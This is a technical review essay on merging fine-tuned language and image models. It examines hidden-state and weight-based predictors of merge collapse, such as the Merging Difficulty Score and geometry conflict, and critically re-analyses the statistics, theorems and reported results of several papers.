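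The choice of calibration data also affects accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced examples from eight image tasks with unrelated images, the accuracy of RegMean++ on those tasks fell from 84.4 to 65.5 per cent. Plain averaging, which uses no data, scored 66.3 per cent. Generated examples may work in place of real ones if they resemble the old task. Buzzega and colleagues' method still beat its competitors on image tasks when it used synthetic pictures of the right classes, though by a smaller margin than with real pictures.

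In *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026) estimate G from the expert's update, so they need no calibration data. Their method, ACTMat, replaces G with DDᵀ, where D is the expert's whole update to the layer. A training step on one token with input x changes the weights by −ηxᵀg, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. Multiplying this change by its transpose gives η²‖g‖²xᵀx, which is G for that token up to a constant. DDᵀ only approximates G because D is the sum of many such steps.

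The unknown constant can distort the merge. In the one-channel example, with a base weight of 0 and updates of 1 and 3, the estimates of G are 1 and 9. The merged weight is then (1 × 1 + 9 × 3)/10 = 2.8 instead of 1.2, because the method treats a large update as evidence of large inputs. Hameed and colleagues found that the constants were often similar across tasks in an image model, but they warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

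On T5-large, ACTMat scored 79.8, almost as high as RegMean. On a merge of three OLMo 3 7B experts that had learned mathematics, coding and instruction-following through reinforcement learning, ACTMat averaged 54.2, slightly above the separate experts' 54.1. RegMean and plain averaging both scored 49.4. TSV, which separates the main directions of the experts' updates before adding them, did best with 55.1. On these experts, ACTMat and TSV used only the weight updates but outperformed RegMean, which measured real activations, by about five points.

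## Hidden-state distance as a warning that a merge will fail

RegMean and its successors use hidden states to improve a merge. A simpler use would be to predict which experts will lose much of their ability when merged. Cao and colleagues, whose merging losses on GLUE appeared earlier, make the fullest case for this. They call this failure merging collapse when the experts work well alone. They set no threshold, so in practice collapse means a large merging loss. They argue that some combinations of tasks collapse under every merging method, and that the distance between the experts' hidden states shows which ones.

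### The tasks that collapse

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5 families on eight GLUE tasks, which gave 64 experts. They merged each base model's eight experts using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. They also took 64 Mistral-7B adapters from the public Lots-of-LoRAs collection, formed 25 random groups of eight, and merged each group with the first three methods.

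About two-thirds of the adapter groups contained at least one task that lost more than 30 per cent, and only one group kept every task within 10 per cent of its expert. Such severe losses are less common among individual tasks than among groups. If each of the eight tasks in a group had an independent 13 per cent risk of a severe loss, about one-third of groups would have none (0.87⁸ ≈ 0.33) and two-thirds would have at least one.

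They compared the influence of task and method using analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. For the GLUE losses, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ when grouped by task and 0.575 when grouped by method. For the adapters, the p-values were 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.987.

The p-value of 0.575 is hard to reconcile with DARE's results. Across the eight base models, DARE lost 42 per cent on average, while the other four methods lost between 21 and 24 per cent. A rough recalculation from the published averages and spreads gives a p-value far below 0.05 when DARE is included, so the test probably left it out. The tiny p-value for tasks is also understated, because the test counts averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP as separate observations even though they usually produce nearly the same score. The safer conclusion is that the methods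 other than DARE tend to fail on the same tasks.

Some of these failures look more like a model giving the same answer every time than like lost knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 63.2 with every method on QQP, the question-matching test. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) report in *GLUE* that 63 per cent of the pairs in that data set are not duplicates, so a model that always answered "no" would get about the same score. The same explanation fits DARE's 31.6 on MRPC, where 68 per cent of the sentence pairs are paraphrases. Such a model might still represent the two kinds of pair differently, in which case adjusting its bias towards one answer could recover part of the score. Cao and colleagues do not test this.

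### The similarity score and the Merging Difficulty Score

The proposed warning sign needs five examples from each task but no labels. Cao and colleagues pool the examples, run every expert on all of them, and measure the average distance d(i, j) between the last-layer hidden states of experts i and j. They then rescale the distances within the group:

HiddenSim(i, j) = (d_max − d(i, j)) / (d_max − d_min).

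The closest pair of experts always gets a similarity of 1 and the most distant pair gets 0. The Merging Difficulty Score (MDS) of an expert is 1 divided by its average similarity to the others, so a higher score predicts a larger loss.

Suppose experts A and B are 2 apart, A and C are 5 apart, and B and C are 6 apart. The similarities for these pairs are 1, 0.25 and 0, respectively. C's average similarity to the other two experts is 0.125 and its MDS is 8, compared with an MDS of 1.6 for A and 2 for B.

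Adding an expert D at distances of 14, 13 and 12 from A, B and C lowers C's MDS to 1.9, although C is as far from A and B as before. The score can therefore rank experts within a group, but a given value means different things in different groups. A group of nearly identical experts and a group of very different ones could even get the same scores. This rules out a fixed cut-off above which a developer should not merge.

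| Task | Averaging | TIES | Smallest loss, any method | MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2.1 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.56 |
| MNLI (does one text imply another?) | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.47 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 15.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.78 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 8.2 | 26.9 | 7.8 | 1.68 |
| QQP (do two questions match?) | 25.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 2.51 |
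| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.73 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.72 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 48.1 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 4.89 |

*Merging loss in per cent and Merging Difficulty Score for eight Qwen2.5-3B experts, from Cao and colleagues. A second list in their paper gives other TIES losses for the last three tasks, but those figures are DARE's.*

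The two tasks with the highest scores also have the largest unavoidable losses. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.89, with a p-value of 0.003.

WNLI is a poor task to base this on. *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) lists only 71 examples in the WNLI development set. Cao and colleagues evidently used that set, because every WNLI score they report for the Qwen models is a multiple of 1/71, which makes each question worth 1.4 points. Wang, Singh and colleagues warn that the set is also adversarial, because it reuses sentences from the training data with the opposite label, so a model that memorised its training examples will get those questions wrong.

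This may explain some strange scores, such as the 12.7 per cent that the merged Qwen2.5-14B model got on WNLI with averaging, where guessing would give about 50. If the model always chose one of the two permitted answers, reversing every answer would give 87.3 per cent, above the expert's 84.5. Answers in the wrong form could also have lowered the score. Either way, WNLI accounts for much of this model's average merging loss, which falls from 19.0 to 9.6 per cent without it.

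Removing WNLI raises the correlation to 0.96, because QQP then has by far the highest value in both columns. Removing QQP as well lowers it to 0.61, or to 0.83 with the scores recalculated among the remaining six tasks. These figures are encouraging, but six tasks are too few to show that the score can rank ordinary cases.

The adapter groups give more reason for doubt. Cao and colleagues report significant correlations in all three groups they tested, but one depends entirely on a single task, which had an MDS of 8.15 and lost at least 68 per cent. The correlation is 0.76 with that task and −0.16 without it. Two other tasks in the group lost at least 30 and 40 per cent under every method, although their scores were only 1.62 and 1.94. Two tasks with higher scores, 2.22 and 2.78, never lost more than 16.3 per cent. So the statement that every collapsed task had a clearly higher MDS is wrong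 for this group, and a developer relying on the score would have missed two of its three severe failures.

### Hidden states against weight conflicts

Cao and colleagues also merged the eight Qwen2.5-3B experts in all 28 possible pairs and compared hidden-state distance with four measures of conflict between task vectors. The two-weight model from earlier, with τ_A = (0.4, 0.6) and τ_B = (0.2, −0.5), illustrates these measures. The signs differ on one of the two weights, so the sign change ratio is 0.5. The magnitude change ratio is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors divided by the sum of their absolute values, or 1.3/1.7 = 0.76. The third measure counts only the difference on the weight whose signs conflict, which gives 1.1/1.7 = 0.65. The fourth is the cosine between the two task vectors, which is −0.57.

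| Measure | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | SLERP | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude change ratio | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.085 | 0.834 |
| Sign change ratio | 0.460 | 0.659 | 0.379 | 0.408 | 0.882 |
| Conflicting magnitude ratio | 0.170 | 0.235 | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.459 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.444 | 0.635 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.145 |

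*P-values for the correlation of each measure with merging loss over 28 pairs, from Cao and colleagues.*

None of the weight measures reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, while hidden-state similarity did for every method except DARE. The paper gives no correlation coefficients, but they can be estimated from the p-values. With 28 independent pairs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 and 0.006 to about 0.51, so hidden-state similarity would explain roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in merging loss. The lowest p-value for a weight measure, 0.085, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, 28 pairs are too few to rule out an effect of weight conflicts.

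However, the 28 pairs are not independent. Each expert appears in seven of them, so one unusual expert can affect a quarter of the data. The WNLI expert is unusual in that its similarity to the other seven ranges from 0 to 0.45 and it has the largest losses in the eight-way merge. If it also merges badly in pairs, its seven points alone could produce much of the correlation. Cao and colleagues use the ordinary test, which treats the pairs as independent, and they do not report the result without WNLI. A suitable test would shuffle the labels of the eight experts, recalculate the correlation for each shuffle, and count how often it matched the real one.

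Another small study, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), found a similar result when merging Qwen2.5 adapters trained on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Before each merge, the study gave both parent models the same questions and counted how often they gave different answers with high confidence. Measures taken by running the parents on questions tracked the later loss of accuracy, while measures of their weights did not, though there were too few merges to rank individual measures. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), by contrast, reports that interference measured at a model's output does not track merge collapse.

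### Replacing one task

In the most practical experiment, Cao and colleagues started with an adapter group whose sixth task had lost 70.8 per cent under TIES and whose highest MDS was 5.05. They made two new groups by replacing that task with others that were more compatible according to the score. The worst loss fell to 17.8 per cent in one group and 19.1 per cent in the other, and the highest MDS fell to 2.52 and 2.89 respectively.

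This was an easy test to pass. The other seven tasks had lost at most 15.5 per cent even with the failing expert in the merge, so the worst loss would fall unless the replacement failed too. At the 13 per cent risk estimated above, two replacements chosen at random would both avoid a loss of more than 30 per cent about three times in four. The paper doesn't include random replacements, which would have been the natural comparison.

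In the original group, the "incompatible" expert lost its own ability but did little harm to its partners, which kept theirs reasonably well. Leaving such an expert out improves the worst score, but the merged model then lacks that skill altogether, so a developer who needs the skill would have to keep the expert as a separate model or module.

### The diameter theorem

Cao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why distance should matter. Let hᵢ(x) be expert i's hidden state for input x, let ĥ(x) be the merged model's, and let E stand for an average over inputs. The squared diameter of the group is the largest average squared distance between two experts,

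Δ² = max over i, j of E‖hᵢ(x) − hⱼ(x)‖²,

and the distortion of a merge is the average squared distance from the merged model to the expert it matches worst,

δ = max over i of E‖ĥ(x) − hᵢ(x)‖².

The theorem gives two bounds for hidden states with d coordinates:

δ ≥ Δ²/4 for every merged model, and

δ ≤ Δ² × d/(2(d + 1)) for some weighted average of the experts.

The lower bound holds because if two experts are Δ apart, no point can be closer than Δ/2 to both. The upper bound comes from Jung's theorem of 1901, which limits the size of the smallest ball that contains a set of points.

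The paper's introduction wrongly describes the upper bound as a lower bound on the distortion of any weighted average. With two experts, the midpoint between their hidden states has a distortion of Δ²/4, which is below the bound of almost Δ²/2 for 4,096 coordinates.

The formal statement has a different error, which is that it gives Δ²/4 as the minimum a merge can attain. If three experts are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the best compromise is the centre, which is 1/√3 from each corner. The smallest possible worst-case squared distance is therefore 1/3, which is more than 1/4 and equals the upper bound for d = 2. For eight experts, each at distance 1 from the others, the minimum is 7/16. How well a group will merge therefore depends on the number of experts and their arrangement as well as the diameter.

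The proof also treats a plain average as an optimal merge, but often it isn't. Suppose seven experts share the hidden state 0 and the eighth has 1. The average is 1/8, which leaves the seven at a squared distance of 0.02 and the eighth at 0.77. Moving the merged state to 1/2 would put all eight at 0.25. This example fits the experiments better than the theorem does, since usually one unusual task fails while the others hold up. It also suggests giving the outlier more weight, whereas RECALL would usually give it less.

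Cao and colleagues add a result from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information one needs to reproduce something to a given accuracy. They conclude that getting below the minimum distortion requires at least log₂ N bits to identify which of N experts to imitate, or 3 bits for eight experts. This conclusion is too strong, because if the eight experts form two tight clusters, one bit identifying the cluster removes most of the distortion. The general idea is still reasonable, since a system that knows which task it faces can use different weights for each task.

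### Low loss does not make hidden states linear

To prove the upper bound, Cao and colleagues assume that averaging weights also averages hidden states:

h(x; α₁θ₁ + … + α_Nθ_N) = α₁h(x; θ₁) + … + α_N h(x; θ_N).

They derive this from linear mode connectivity, the existence of a straight low-loss path between models, but such a path does not imply that averaging the weights averages the hidden states. Suppose a network has the hidden state h = abx and answers "yes" whenever h is positive. One expert has (a, b) = (1, 3) and another has (3, 1), so for x = 1 both have the hidden state 3. Every model on the path between them answers "yes", so the error never changes, but the averaged weights (2, 2) give a hidden state of 4 instead of 3.

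Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, proved that if two models make few errors, and hidden states and outputs vary linearly along the path between them, up to a change of length, then the models along that path also make few errors. The proof does not show that a merge will fail when hidden states vary nonlinearly. In every image network they tested, low error along the path did occur together with linear variation, but this may not hold for other networks.

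Linearity may still hold approximately for other reasons. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found it in image models and T5 models that had been fine-tuned from one base on different tasks, even where there was no low-loss path between them. They left a full study of large language models to later work. They also derived a bound on the deviation from linearity, which for two models is approximately

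α(1 − α)(λ/2)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where λ limits how sharply the hidden state curves as the weights change. In the example above, λ is 1, the squared distance between the experts is 8, and α is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 × 8 = 1, exactly the gap between 4 and 3. Because the bound grows with the square of the distance, the linear picture is least secure for experts that have moved far apart, and those are the merges a warning is most needed for.

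The assumption of low loss also undermines the theorem's purpose. If every weighted average of the experts has low loss on all of their tasks, the merge cannot collapse. If the assumption holds for only some tasks, the theorem does not cover performance on the others.

Even the sound lower bound applies only to hidden states and does not limit performance. It holds for any single model, so one trained jointly on all the tasks must also be at least Δ/2 away from one of the experts, yet it may do every task well. Wang, Singh and colleagues found that training one model on all the GLUE tasks worked better than training a separate model for each. A merged model can therefore be far from an expert without having lost the expert's ability.

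### Does distance cause the failure?

Hidden-state distance and merging loss could both result from how much an expert had to learn. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) examined 81 Lots-of-LoRAs tasks on which the adapters reached at least 99 per cent accuracy. They merged each adapter repeatedly with random partners and used its average accuracy afterwards as its mergeability score. Adapters scored higher on tasks that the base model already did well. Those with scores below 0.2 had the largest updates, with an average norm of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 in the higher score ranges.

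Part of this relationship follows almost automatically from the base model's accuracy on each task. If the expert gets 100 per cent on a task, a merge that erased its whole update would lose 20 per cent if the base model gets 80, but 80 per cent if the base model gets 20. An unfamiliar task probably also requires a larger update, which would move the expert's hidden states further from the other models'. Cao and colleagues do not control for the base model's accuracy, so their results cannot show whether distance predicts anything that this accuracy does not.

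Rahamim and colleagues go further and argue that mergeability depends mainly on the expert itself and little on its partners. They trained adapters on Llama 3.2 3B that each corrected one factual error. Adapters that had survived every random merge also survived merges with fragile ones. This fits the swap experiment, in which seven experts did fairly well alongside one that failed. But adapters chosen for surviving every earlier merge are the least likely to be affected by their partners, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary adapters.

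Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, dispute the idea that mergeability is a fixed trait. They merged 190 pairs of image classifiers with five methods and combined 28 measures into a linear predictor of the result. On pairs that included a task the predictor had not seen, its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.54 for one version of CLIP and 0.65 for another. The useful measures varied with the merging method.

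Hidden-state measures added little to that predictor. Removing all of them changed the correlation by +0.002 on one model and −0.059 on the other, while removing the gradient measures lowered it by 0.149 and 0.131. Gradients measure how each task's loss would change with the weights or the input, which is closer to what a merge has to preserve, but computing them requires labelled examples. These results make it less likely that hidden-state distance is a general measure of mergeability. They do not refute Cao and colleagues' finding for language models, because the experiments used image models and averaged hidden states over the examples before comparing them.

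Changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on the merged model gives better evidence about causes than a correlation does. *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024) reduced the difference between a merged model's hidden states and those of the experts, which improved the performance of existing merging methods. This supports the view that distorted hidden states cause some of the damage. But the correction is applied after merging and does not change the distance between the original experts, so the result does not show that merging distant experts is bound to fail.

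*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) instead adapted the experts before merging them, using MergeBench's five experts for each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The adaptation raised average performance for all five merging methods on both models, and the best merges scored 102.9 and 104.6 per cent of the experts' average. The tasks were the same before and after, so merging success depends on how the experts are trained as well as on the choice of tasks.

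MDS has no threshold that applies from one group to the next, which a warning that works across merges would need. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an interference score with a fixed threshold of 0.0019. In its evaluations, only destructive merges exceeded the threshold, including some whose outcome the study had predicted in advance.

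## Judging compatibility from the weight updates alone

Every signal based on hidden states requires running the models on texts, and the result depends on which texts are chosen. A developer who downloads finished experts may have no suitable texts but always has the weights, and could do without texts if the weight updates alone showed what a merge would damage. Cao and colleagues tested four measures of conflict between weight updates, and none significantly predicted merging loss. But those measures treat an update as a long list of separate numbers, and a comparison that takes into account the structure of each weight matrix might do better.

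### What an update reveals about inputs

Suppose a layer computes Wx and D is the update to W. For an input x, the layer's output changes by Dx, and the squared length of that change is

‖Dx‖² = xᵀCx, with C = DᵀD.

C therefore gives the size of the disturbance for any input. The weights are enough to compute C, but not to determine which inputs the layer receives on an older task.

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives a formula that separates the two. An SVD of D yields input directions vⱼ with strengths σⱼ. If the rows of K are the old task's inputs, the total squared change is

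‖KDᵀ‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ²‖Kvⱼ‖².

The harm an update does depends on whether the old inputs lie along its directions, so a small update can do great harm and a large one none. Two updates can also overlap heavily without causing any forgetting.

The argument for doing without K relies on the idea behind ACTMat, that a weight update contains information about the inputs that produced it. If that information is accurate, comparing C for the old and new updates should show whether the new update will interfere with the old task.

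### Geometry conflict

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, make this comparison with the Bures–Wasserstein distance, which for two such matrices A and B is

d²(A, B) = tr A + tr B − 2 tr[(A^½ B A^½)^½],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing d² by tr A + tr B gives the geometry conflict, which lies between 0 and 1. For diagonal matrices with entries aᵢ and bᵢ it reduces to

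conflict = Σᵢ(√aᵢ − √bᵢ)² / Σᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ).

If the diagonals are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the conflict is (4 + 4)/8 = 1. If they are (4, 0) and (1, 0), it is 1/5 = 0.2. In the second case, both updates act on the same input direction and differ only in size. A difference in size alone can still produce a high score. If one update is ten times smaller than the other along the same direction, the conflict is 0.80.

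A conflict of 1 means the two updates respond to entirely separate input directions. OPCM is designed to create this separation, because an update that doesn't respond to the other task's inputs cannot change how the model processes them. The pair with the highest conflict score may therefore be the safest to add together.

A conflict of 0 can also be misleading. D and −D have the same C, because the minus signs cancel, so their conflict is 0, but adding them erases both. C depends on which inputs an update responds to and how strongly, but not on what the update does to the output. Two experts that learned to answer the same question in incompatible formats could therefore have a conflict of 0 in every layer. This is a serious gap if *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* is right that models stop being mergeable after learning conflicting conventions, and that drifting apart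 does not by itself prevent a merge.

### Forgetting in Qwen3 models

Wang and colleagues tested whether geometry conflict tracks forgetting in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Each model learned 14 subjects in sequence from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers repeated the sequence with plain tuning, EWC, a replay method called FOREVER, and AimMerging. After each subject, they measured how far scores on earlier subjects had fallen from their best.

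They compared three signals with this forgetting: the size of the latest update, the average conflict between pairs of task updates, and the mismatch between the task updates and the current model state (everything that training has changed so far).

| Steps included | Update size | Conflict between pairs | Mismatch with model state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 | 0.48 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.6B | 0.31 | −0.54 | 0.16 |
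| 1.7B | 0.47 | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4B | 0.37 | −0.28 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.69 |
| 14B | 0.55 | −0.29 | 0.86 |
| Plain tuning | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| EWC | −0.35 | −0.51 | 0.42 |
| FOREVER | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| AimMerging | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.01 |

*Rank correlation with forgetting, from Wang and colleagues. A positive number means that a higher signal went with more forgetting; their appendix uses the opposite sign.*

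Mismatch with the model state has the strongest overall correlation of the three, at 0.59. The correlation rises from 0.16 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the largest. This fits the idea that a new update has to be compatible with everything the model has already learned, not just with each earlier task separately.

The main text reports a correlation of 0.30 between pairwise conflict and forgetting, but this is an absolute value. The correlation is negative, so steps with more conflict tended to have less forgetting, the opposite of what a measure of conflict should show. One possible reason is that updates on separate input directions disturb each other less.

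The correlations for individual model sizes are also less certain than they look, because each size has only four training runs, one for each strategy. The 95 per cent interval at 14B extends from 0.32 to 0.87, and the interval at 0.6B includes zero. Wang and colleagues also calculated a second version of the mismatch but did not clearly define how it differs from the first. Its overall correlation was 0.45, slightly below that of update size.

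A simpler signal, the size of the merged update, did better than any of these. Its correlation with forgetting is 0.64, as reported in the appendix. The mismatch score also depends on size, so it may partly measure the same thing. If the accumulated change points in the same direction as one task's update but is five times as large, the mismatch is already 16/26 = 0.62. The accumulated change and the forgetting may also both grow as a sequence goes on, in which case the number of tasks so far would partly predict forgetting. The paper does not test this.

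The last row of the table is the most relevant to merging. Mismatch with the model state tracked forgetting well under plain tuning but not at all under AimMerging. Wang and colleagues suggest that forgetting varied too little under AimMerging for mismatch to explain, which is plausible because final forgetting was only 0.6 to 1.1 points. Even so, the strongest evidence for using mismatch as a signal comes from ordinary training, and the results do not show that it can identify a bad merge.

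### Overlap and gradients

Subspace overlap is another way to compare updates without any inputs. The subspace alignment ratio measures how much of update Dᵢ lies in the strongest input directions Vⱼ of another update:

ratio = ‖DᵢVⱼ‖ / ‖Dᵢ‖.

If Dᵢ is the row (3, 4) and the other update mainly uses the first input, the ratio is 3/5 = 0.6. Wang and colleagues average the ratios computed in both directions. Like geometry conflict, this average does not change when one update is multiplied by −1.

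Over 1,820 pairs of tasks, the alignment ratio and geometry conflict had a correlation of only 0.27, so they are not interchangeable. But neither was much use for predicting which old task a new one would harm. Geometry conflict had a correlation of 0.02 with the immediate change in an old task's score, and no pairwise measure had a correlation with that change above 0.04 in absolute value.

In the worst case, the 4B model learned mathematics under EWC, and its score fell by 12.9 points on history, 9.7 on law and 9.1 on biology. Their conflicts with mathematics were 0.12, 0.05 and 0.82 respectively. One bad training step had damaged many subjects at once, regardless of how their updates compared with the one for mathematics.

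Two proposals make narrower comparisons. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses the angles between update subspaces to predict forgetting. *OPLoRA* (2025) compares a LoRA update with the strongest directions of the base model's weights. This is a more natural way to protect general abilities that have no task vector. The OPLoRA-128 variant had the best average score on tests of earlier abilities.

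Gradient conflict, the cosine between two tasks' loss gradients, adds information that C leaves out. When it is negative, a small training step for one task increases the other's loss. After one training step from the same base, D is proportional to the negative gradient, so updates D and −D come from gradients with a cosine of −1. Gradient conflict would therefore detect the cancellation that geometry conflict misses.

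In the Qwen3 results, the two signals mostly flagged different layers. About 90 per cent of the layers with the highest geometry conflict were in the feed-forward blocks or the value projections of the attention layers. About 85 per cent of the layers with the most negative gradients were in the query and key projections, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. Only 1 to 3 per cent of comparisons in each type of layer had a negative cosine.

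Gradients tracked forgetting less well, with a correlation of at most 0.32 in absolute value, but tracked the average score on old tasks better. The lowest gradient cosine had a correlation of 0.46 with that average, compared with 0.28 in absolute value for the mismatch. But gradients require labelled examples, so using them gives up the main advantage of a weights-only method. The cosine between the task vectors would detect the simple case of D and −D without any data.

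### How GCWM merges updates

Wang and colleagues built a merging method on geometry conflict, called Geometry-Conflict Wasserstein Merging (GCWM). It works layer by layer and needs the base model and the experts' updates, but no data during the merge.

1. Find a shared basis. Take the strongest input directions of each update from an SVD, 16 per update by default, and combine them into one set of perpendicular directions Q. Express each C in this basis as B = QᵀCQ.
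2. Measure the conflict between every pair of updates and take a weighted average, g.
3. Compute the barycentre B̄, the matrix with the smallest weighted sum of squared Bures–Wasserstein distances to all the B matrices.
4. Multiply each update by B̄^(−½), merge the results, and multiply the merged update by B̄^½. The merging rule here is WUDI, an existing method that optimises the merged update without data.
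5. Mix this geometry-aware update with an ordinary WUDI merge, using a gate α that rises with the conflict:

Δ_merge = αΔ_geo + (1 − α)Δ_plain.

6. Add only the change since the previous merge, scaled by a coefficient η:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + η(Δ_merge,ₜ − Δ_merge,ₜ₋₁).

For diagonal matrices with equal weights, the barycentre averages the square roots of the entries and squares the result. The barycentre of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (1, 1), whereas the ordinary average is (2, 2). If the merging rule were plain averaging, the two multiplications in step 4 would cancel exactly. The barycentre can affect the result only because WUDI responds differently to the rescaled updates.

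The gate is an S-shaped function of g, halfway between its minimum and maximum when g equals a threshold, 0.12 by default. High conflict only shifts the mixture towards the geometry-aware version, and does not make GCWM add less of the new update.

The gate also sometimes uses a signal that tracked forgetting less well. GCWM can compare the newest update with the previous merged state, or it can keep the earlier updates and compare all the updates in pairs. In the runs that Wang and colleagues timed, the number of updates in the merge grew from one to three, so GCWM was keeping them separate. The gate therefore depended on pairwise conflict, whose correlation with forgetting was weaker and had the unexpected sign.

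Keeping every update also means that, with a constant η, step 6 produces the same final model as if GCWM had merged all the updates once at the end, because the intermediate merges cancel. For example, if η is 0.1 and the merged update for a weight is 2 after the first task and 3 after the second, the weight moves by 0.2 and then by 0.1. The total is 0.3, which is η times the latest merged update. Task order therefore has no effect unless the task weights depend on it, but storage grows with every task.

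Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much GCWM can increase an old task's loss relative to the ordinary merge. The bound rises with g and with the distance between the two merged updates. The proof assumes that the first-order effect on the loss is at most a constant times the spread of the C matrices, which is most of what one would want to prove. The bound limits only how much worse GCWM can be than the ordinary merge, so the evidence that GCWM is better comes from experiments.

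### GCWM's results

The first test used the same 14 subjects, with 1,000 training examples for each.

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential tuning | 24.4 | 36.8 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| FOREVER, with replay | 24.7 | 38.5 | 54.7 | 59.6 | 66.5 |
| OPCM | 26.8 | 41.7 | 58.2 | 61.9 | 66.6 |
| AimMerging | 26.5 | 41.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| GCWM | 27.1 | 43.5 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 67.8 |
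| Joint training | 27.5 | 44.4 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 68.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent over the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, from Wang and colleagues.*

GCWM scored higher than every method except joint training at every model size. On the 8B model it reached 63.7 per cent, compared with 55.2 for plain tuning and 65.3 for joint training. OPCM and AimMerging also achieved most of that improvement over plain tuning, so most of it does not depend on geometry conflict. GCWM beat the better of those two by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

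Even this lead is uncertain at two sizes. A summary in the appendix lists AimMerging at 27.1 per cent for 0.6B and 67.8 per cent for 14B, the same scores that the main comparison lists for GCWM. Either someone copied GCWM's results into the wrong row or the two methods tied. The paper also lists AimMerging as data-free, although the published method rehearses stored examples, so the comparison may use a different version.

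None of the tables includes the untuned Qwen3 models as a baseline. This baseline matters because GCWM's default η is only 0.1, which may keep the merged model close to its base. A merged model close to a strong base could score well without gaining much from the experts.

The second test taught the models mathematics and code, with 30,000 examples of each, and averaged six tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

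| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential tuning | 37.4 | 51.9 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
| FOREVER, with replay | 40.0 | 58.3 | 72.5 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| TIES | 39.8 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| OPCM | 38.8 | 56.8 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| GCWM | 40.0 | 58.3 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Joint training | 40.7 | 57.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

*Average score in per cent, from Wang and colleagues. The text of the paper gives GCWM 62.6 at 1.7B, but the six scores in its table average 58.3.*

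GCWM scored 74.3 at 14B, ahead of OPCM but below the 75.9 that FOREVER reached with replay. At 4B, it scored 1.3 points below plain sequential tuning, a poor result for a method meant to prevent forgetting. Replay beat joint training at four of the five sizes, so joint training is not an upper limit here.

Removing parts of GCWM had little effect on the smallest model but more on larger ones. On the 14 subjects at 0.6B, removing the gate or replacing the barycentre with an ordinary average lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.4 points. On mathematics and code, removing the gate lowered the score by 1.6 points at 1.7B and 4.6 at 8B, while replacing the barycentre lowered it by 1.3 and 3.7 points respectively.

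"Without the gate" means using the geometry-aware update everywhere. At 8B this version scored 67.9, below TIES at 69.9, so the improvement depends on mixing in some of the ordinary merge. Wang and colleagues don't report results for the ordinary WUDI merge alone or for a fixed mixture of the two, so we can't tell whether the gate helps because it responds to conflict or only because it avoids an extreme setting.

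The coefficient η had a much larger effect than the gate's settings. On the 8B model, raising η from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the average from 70.8 to 34.3, whereas changing the gate's threshold or steepness moved it by less than two points. The comparison between the two η values does not depend on this experiment's row for the default settings, which probably contains an error. That row gives an average of 67.3, while the main table gives 72.5, and four of its six scores are identical to those of the 14B model.

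GCWM is slow for a merging method. Merging one, two and three updates on the 8B model took 21, 41 and 60 minutes. If each further update added another 20 minutes, merging after every task in a sequence of 14 would take about 35 hours in total. That may be acceptable for an offline job, and the final model runs as fast as its base.

### Comparing weight-based and hidden-state signals

Cao and colleagues found that hidden-state distance predicts failed merges and weight conflicts do not. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two studies define conflict differently. For updates D and −D, the earlier measures show the greatest possible disagreement, with every non-zero sign reversed and a cosine of −1, while geometry conflict is 0. For updates on separate input directions, the cosine is 0 and geometry conflict is 1. The failure of one kind of measure is therefore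 little evidence that the other will fail.

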